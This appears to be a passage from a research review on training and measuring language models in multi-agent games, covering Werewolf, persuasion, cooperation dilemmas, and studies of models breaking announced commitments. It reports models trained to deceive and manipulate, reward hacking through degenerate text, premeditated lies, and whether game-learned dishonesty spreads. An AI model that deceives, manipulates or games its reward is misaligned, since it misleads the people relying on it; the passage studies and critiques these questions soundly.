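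The large model played against teams of experienced people and won five of ten games as the villagers and seven of ten as the werewolves. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its overall win rate across these 20 games runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, so the model could be somewhat worse or much better than its opponents. In 30 games with mixed teams of people and models, it won 61.8 per cent, compared with the human average of 54 per cent.

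Players judging whether each participant was human or AI were right about this model 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Most of the difference came from imitation, since players were right about the imitation-only model 53.0 per cent of the time.

Ye and colleagues also replaced the guard with a hunter, who may shoot another player when eliminated. The trained model's average win rate was 56.3 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4o's 56.0, and it won only 46 per cent of its games against GPT-4o, although they describe the result as strong generalisation.

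### Hidden persuaders in a simulated city

In CONSCIENTIA, Sinha and colleagues set a hidden-role game in a simplified New York City, with 150 travellers and 100 persuaders that all start as Qwen3-4B. The travellers try to reach their destinations while avoiding billboards. The persuaders pose as helpful strangers and try to send them past billboards to earn advertising revenue. Both sides train with KTO for ten rounds, with new simulations after each one.

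The travellers' success rate rose unevenly from 46.0 to 57.3 per cent. Even in their safest round, which was not the round with the most successful journeys, 70.7 per cent visited a billboard. The persuaders' influence remained high but declined slightly in the better rounds, so there is little evidence from the experiment that the persuaders learned a stronger strategy.

Travellers rejected more than 90 per cent of individual suggestions to visit a billboard, yet most ended up at one. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to persistent manipulation. Among travellers who met one persuader once, 56.6 per cent visited a billboard, compared with 94.8 per cent of those who met persuaders several times. However, a traveller who wanders for longer will tend to meet more persuaders and pass more billboards, and the measure counts every billboard visit, whatever caused it.

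The labels may also have restricted learning. Sinha and colleagues label whole journeys, but in the Werewolf experiment, labelling separate moves worked better. Three language models that rated the journeys agreed reasonably well on whether travellers pursued their goals (0.648, where 1 is perfect agreement), but poorly on whether they had resisted manipulation (0.204).

### One model in every role

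Jiang and colleagues returned to rewarding wins, with one Qwen3-4B model playing both villagers and werewolves. Winners got +1 and losers 0, and players eliminated early kept only 75 per cent of their reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent when they used the trained model. The paper also compares how often surviving and eliminated players showed certain behaviours:

| Behaviour | Survivors (%) | Eliminated players (%) |
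|---|---|---|
| Werewolf conceals identity | 59 | 35 |
| Werewolf misdirects votes | 43 | 26 |
| Werewolf helps a teammate | 41 | 32 |
| Villager protects a player with powers | 32 | 14 |
| Villager recognises deception | 51 | 34 |

Jiang and colleagues describe these behaviours as emerging from training. But the table doesn't compare the model before and after training, and the model was first trained to imitate games played by human experts. Players who survive longer also have more chances to show each behaviour, which could explain part of the differences.

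In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on conversations between two people with conflicting goals. It learned to offer compromises, such as fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. GPT-5 rated it as seeking compromise and mutual benefit more than it had before this training. GPT-5 also supplied the reward, which included points for a good relationship, so the cooperation did not emerge from purely selfish goals.

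The main failure was reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model did this by writing the degenerate text mentioned earlier. The researchers stopped training when too many turns failed their quality filter or when the model's word choices became steadily more random. Small models also struggled to follow long conversations and sometimes repeated what other players had said.

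### Bluffing in poker, or a habit that spreads?

Ye and colleagues compare deception in Werewolf to bluffing in poker, because the game permits it. They call it fundamentally different from real-world deception, but add that developers should keep it within games. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) identifies two limits on the harm that game-playing agents can do: each game resets, and in Liar's Poker the agent can only bid, challenge or bid again. These limits apply less well to language models, because resetting a game doesn't undo changes to a model's parameters, and a model that has learned to mislead in conversation can do so outside the game using the same words.

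Sarkar and colleagues think their crewmates' untruthfulness could be dangerous outside the game. Zhang and colleagues warn that the ability to influence a group could also be used to manipulate people.

The experiments don't settle the dispute, because their tests of generalisation measure whether playing skill carries over to similar games, not whether the models become less honest in other tasks. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map and the number of players, Ye and colleagues added a role, and Zhang and colleagues changed the opponents.

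Dishonesty can spread in other kinds of training too. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models behaved dishonestly after fine-tuning on ordinary data with as little as 1 per cent misaligned examples mixed in. But those examples did not come from a game in which everyone accepts lying.

Honesty can also carry over into a game. *Four Bridges* (2026) found deceptive behaviour in every frontier model it tested in a multi-agent game, at rates from 6 to 100 per cent. Two honesty methods developed for other settings reduced the deception in Qwen3.6-27B. *Four Bridges* speculates that dispositions learned in training are unlikely to be specific to one game, but it did not test whether models trained to deceive in a game also deceive outside it.

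Some evidence suggests that context can limit the spread of bad behaviour. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when later prompts don't ask for it. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that this can prevent narrow training from making a model misaligned more broadly. Anthropic found that the method's effect sometimes weakened with longer training, and that it was hard to predict which prompts would work. The rules of Werewolf might limit the spread of deception in a similar way, by making it part of the assigned role, but none of the game experiments tested this.

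## Measuring strategic behaviour

An agent can score highly in a game because it cooperates well, exploits a weak partner, or happens to have a generous one. A single measure rarely distinguishes these causes, and different measures can rank the same agents differently.

### Own payoff and total welfare

Total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, does not show how those payoffs are divided. In the Trust-and-Split experiments by Piche and colleagues, two selfish agents earn 27.5 points each per round, for a total of 55.0. Replacing one of them with a cooperator trained on the sum of both payoffs raises the total to 68.1. The remaining selfish agent then earns 50.6 points, while the cooperator earns 17.5, 10 fewer than the agent it replaced.

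An agent's own payoff measures how well it did only with a particular partner, and it doesn't explain why. The selfish agent earns 50.6 points, slightly more than the 49.9 that two cooperators each earn when paired, but only because its partner gives coins away. Reporting both players' payoffs for every pairing avoids both problems.

### Self-play and cross-play

The cross-play matrix below lists these payoffs and adds the reciprocators that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment. Each entry is the row agent's average points per round.

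| | With a selfish agent | With a cooperator | With a reciprocator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Cooperator | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| Reciprocator | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 37.6 |

Self-play scores are the entries on the diagonal, where each agent plays with another of its own type. The cooperator has the highest self-play score but the lowest average over all partners. That average gives the three types of partner equal weight, as if they were equally common. A developer who expects mostly selfish partners, or mostly cooperators, does best with a selfish agent, while one who expects mostly reciprocators does best with a reciprocator.

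Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same random seed, so the matrix's 41.6 points for two reciprocators come from a model playing a copy of itself. Copies can share habits that separately trained agents lack, such as the crewmates' silence in Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us. Pairing reciprocators from different seeds would show whether they can also cooperate with agents other than their own copies.

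In cross-play, the model that Piche and colleagues prompted to play tit-for-tat reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other two games it cooperated less reliably than the trained agents.

### When self-play hides a fixed habit

Copies of a model can cooperate without responding to the game at all. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this with five released models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If every player contributes an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 units when p is 0.1 but only 4 when p is 0.9, so meeting the target is worthwhile only when the risk is high.

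Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game. They also contributed 20 units each when p was zero and there was nothing to prevent. Grok 4.20 also reached the target in every game, but its players contributed more and kept an average of 5.0 units, compared with 20.0 for Gemini. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

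Huynh and colleagues then paired each model with five scripted partners and found the best response by trying every possible sequence of ten moves. The models played optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share that most models contributed anyway. Contributing early can be a reasonable way to find out what the partners will do, but Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts after the outcome was certain, when no belief about the partners could justify it.

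### Distance from equilibrium and regret

Distance from equilibrium measures how safe a strategy is from exploitation in a two-player zero-sum game, but it is a poor measure of how well players do in a social dilemma. In the game with the shared pool, contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk below 100%, even when it makes the players lose most of what they could have kept. Huynh and colleagues therefore also compare each group's payoff with the highest average payoff it could have reached.

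Regret compares an agent with its own alternatives. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, use the standard definition, which in terms of payoffs is

regret = payoff from the best single move, played in every round − payoff actually earned.

Regret calculations hold the other players' moves fixed. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls towards zero, and when every player learns this way, their play approaches a form of equilibrium. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4, which is now several generations old, behaved like a no-regret learner in many tests but failed to in some simple ones.

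Holding the other players' moves fixed makes regret misleading when they reciprocate. Take a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat:

| Strategy | Payoff earned | Best single move in hindsight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The cooperator's partner cooperated ten times, so the formula assigns constant defection a score of 10 × 5 = 50 points. A player who defected every round would actually have scored 14, because tit-for-tat retaliates. Every cooperative move in this game adds 1 or 2 points of regret, even if it leads to better results in later rounds. Low regret therefore indicates good play only against opponents who don't react to the player's moves.

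### Training an agent to find weaknesses

A cross-play matrix reveals a weakness only if one of its agents exploits it. To search for other weaknesses, researchers can train a new agent to learn a best response to a frozen opponent, as Piche and colleagues did. If the new agent learns to earn more than it would by cooperating, at the frozen agent's expense, the frozen agent is exploitable.

Apart from chance variation between games, the amount the trained attacker earns against the frozen agent is a lower bound on the most that any opponent could earn against it. If the attacker gains nothing, another opponent might still earn a lot, because the attacker may have trained badly or for too short a time.

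If Piche and colleagues had stopped training at step 100, GPT-5 nano would have looked safe, because their attacker needed about 150 steps to begin exploiting it. Their attackers' failure against the reciprocators is more convincing because the same method had found weaknesses in other models in the same game, but the result still comes from one attacker model and one training method. An attacker that starts with some experience of lying about its hand would be a harder test.

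More attackers would also cost more. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on one H100 processor.

### Working out a strategy from moves

Payoffs don't reveal an agent's strategy, but its moves can. The usual method is to measure how often the agent cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. If nobody makes mistakes, four familiar strategies give these patterns, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

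| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |

Two cooperative agents that never make mistakes will both cooperate in every round, so their play can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger or unconditional cooperation. Researchers need scripted partners or deliberate errors to observe the other three outcomes, in which one or both players defect.

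Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, introduced errors into 30-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Gemma 3 12B. A program reversed each move with probability 0.1 and recorded the move the agent had intended. Agents prompted only to maximise their payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09 when they couldn't exchange messages and 0.22 when they could.

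The researchers also ran a library of known strategies on the recorded games and counted how often each strategy's move matched the agent's intended move. These agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat when they played without messages, and more forgiving versions when they played with them. A close match does not show that the model follows that strategy's rule, since many strategies choose the same move in most situations.

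### Private plans and public announcements

Moves alone can't show whether an agent intended to break a promise when it made it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents play ten rounds, each with three stages:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, stating the action it intends and what it will announce.
2. The agents announce their actions in turn, and each can read the earlier announcements.
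3. Each agent privately chooses its actual action.

An agent breaks its announcement if its action in stage 3 differs from what it announced in stage 2. The break counts as premeditated if the announcement differed from the agent's private plan. The study covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with about 126,000 observations.

In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 points and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 points of enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, or 1.2 points. The table gives the percentage of announcements that the agents broke when all five used the same model, with the premeditated share of those breaks in brackets:

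| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, where someone must give up a small reward | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Weakest Link, where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3 (76) | 0 | 25.0 (75) |

The rates of broken announcements depend so much on the game that none of them describes a model in general. They also don't measure harm. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99, almost the maximum for the group. Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second, but it kept ordering the expensive dish, so it became more honest without becoming more cooperative.

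When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama did worse because it treats announcements as commitments while the other models don't. The results in their appendix only partly fit this explanation. A single Llama agent also did worse than four GPT-5.2 agents, but two Llama agents averaged 2.85 points more than the three GPT-5.2 agents they played with.

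Shi and colleagues caution that a private plan is text the model generates and may not reflect the process that produces its action, so they call their measure self-reported premeditation. An agent may also follow its plan partly because it has just reread it, since the prompts show the plan again before the agent makes its announcement and before it acts. In games with more than two actions, the published formula also counts some breaks in which the final action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, although they write that it excludes them.

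Private reasoning can also fail to reveal a planned lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents to deceive, and these broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. The program's random errors also broke some sincere promises. A classifier given the text of the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling these from planned lies. One given the model's internal activations separated them perfectly, but only 25 of the 1,261 cases were sincere promises. The researchers also recorded the activations as the model stated its move, so the classifier may have detected the move rather than an intention to deceive.

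### Benchmarks with many partners

Three larger benchmarks compare agents across many partners or scenarios. They mainly test models that haven't been trained on the games, so they can provide a baseline for game training but don't measure its effects.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well six models cooperate in four social dilemmas under different rules. Depending on the rules, players can meet repeatedly, see a new partner's record, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that attach payments to certain moves. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without such rules and at most 0.32 with records of past behaviour, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. Mediators and contracts worked best, although all these rules can support full cooperation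 in theory.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulate users switching to models that earn more. A model's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below. Its fitness is its payoff against the final population. If the agents in the Trust-and-Split table above started in equal numbers, only reciprocators would remain, and the fitness scores would be 41.6 for the reciprocator, 37.1 for the cooperator and 30.0 for the selfish agent. In CoopEval, the simulation raised the average payoff under repetition from 0.59 to 0.99, so less successful models had caused much of the shortfall.

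The Concordia contest tested whether agents can cooperate in unfamiliar situations. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote programs around the same model, Gemma 2 9B, for scenarios such as haggling and organising a strike. The final scenarios and some of the partners were new to the agents. Some scenarios consisted mostly of copies of one agent, while others placed the agent among unfamiliar ones. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and did particularly badly when they had to persuade others or discourage antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

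*PieArena* uses negotiation exercises from business schools to measure how much value a deal creates beyond what both sides could get elsewhere (the surplus) and how the sides divide it. The surplus can be measured by having a model negotiate with itself, but measuring how well the model claims value for itself requires games against others. The main finding is that GPT-5, a 2025 model, took 60.3 per cent of the surplus in price bargaining against trained business students. In a job negotiation over seven issues, the students took slightly more than half, but the difference was not statistically significant.

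### What can distort the results

Famous games may appear many times in a model's training data. The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's simplicity or familiarity helped. Piche and colleagues hide the game's name, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. A model is less likely to recognise a new game such as Trust-and-Split.

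Small changes to the prompt can change the result. Huynh and colleagues' main prompt hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints raised Qwen3-235B's average contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units, while Gemini's stayed at 20. At zero risk, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final payoff mattered lowered its contribution from 18.0 to 0.3. Some apparent generosity may therefore come from a prompt that never states the player's goal. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the order of the moves and their labels can matter too.

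A training method that sometimes fails can look reliable if it is run only a few times. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight reciprocator runs by Piche and colleagues ended in greedy play. If the true failure rate is one in four, three runs will all succeed 42 per cent of the time. Even eight runs leave the rate uncertain, because two failures in eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The average of 41.6 points also combines two different outcomes. If the two failed runs earned the greedy payoff of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

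Most experiments test only one game length. In the ten-round game by Huynh and colleagues, almost all the Qwen groups missed the target because their players stopped contributing in the last round. Every group would have succeeded if its players had repeated their previous moves, so the same players could look cooperative in a game without a known end.

Varying the expected length of a game can show whether models look ahead, but only if the values are well chosen. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition supported cooperation about equally well whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. At their payoffs, cooperating with a grim-trigger or tit-for-tat player is worthwhile whenever that chance is at least 0.5, so even models that look ahead would have had little reason to behave differently across these values. A test would need to include values below 0.5 to show whether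 models look ahead.

Weak opponents can make an agent look skilled. Tewolde and colleagues compared six models in a public-goods game with contracts. Qwen3-30B had the second-highest average payoff when all six were equally common, but ranked second to last after their simulation reduced the share of less successful models.

### Testing honesty and safety outside the game

Game scores can't show whether a model that learns to make false claims in a game also becomes less honest elsewhere. Piche and colleagues report no test of honesty or safety outside the games for the model that misstated the rules of rock-paper-scissors. Tennant and colleagues found that habits of play can appear in responses to unrelated prompts with no payoffs, but they did not measure honesty.

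A direct test would give the model the same tasks, such as reporting its own mistakes or describing a product's faults to a customer, before and after game training. As in the bargaining experiments, researchers would also need a second model with the same amount of training but a different reward, to separate the effect of training for profit from the effect of more training in general.

The tasks would have to cover several settings, because honesty in one setting does not reliably predict honesty in another. In *PieArena*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 6.4 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 46.8 per cent in negotiations over price alone.
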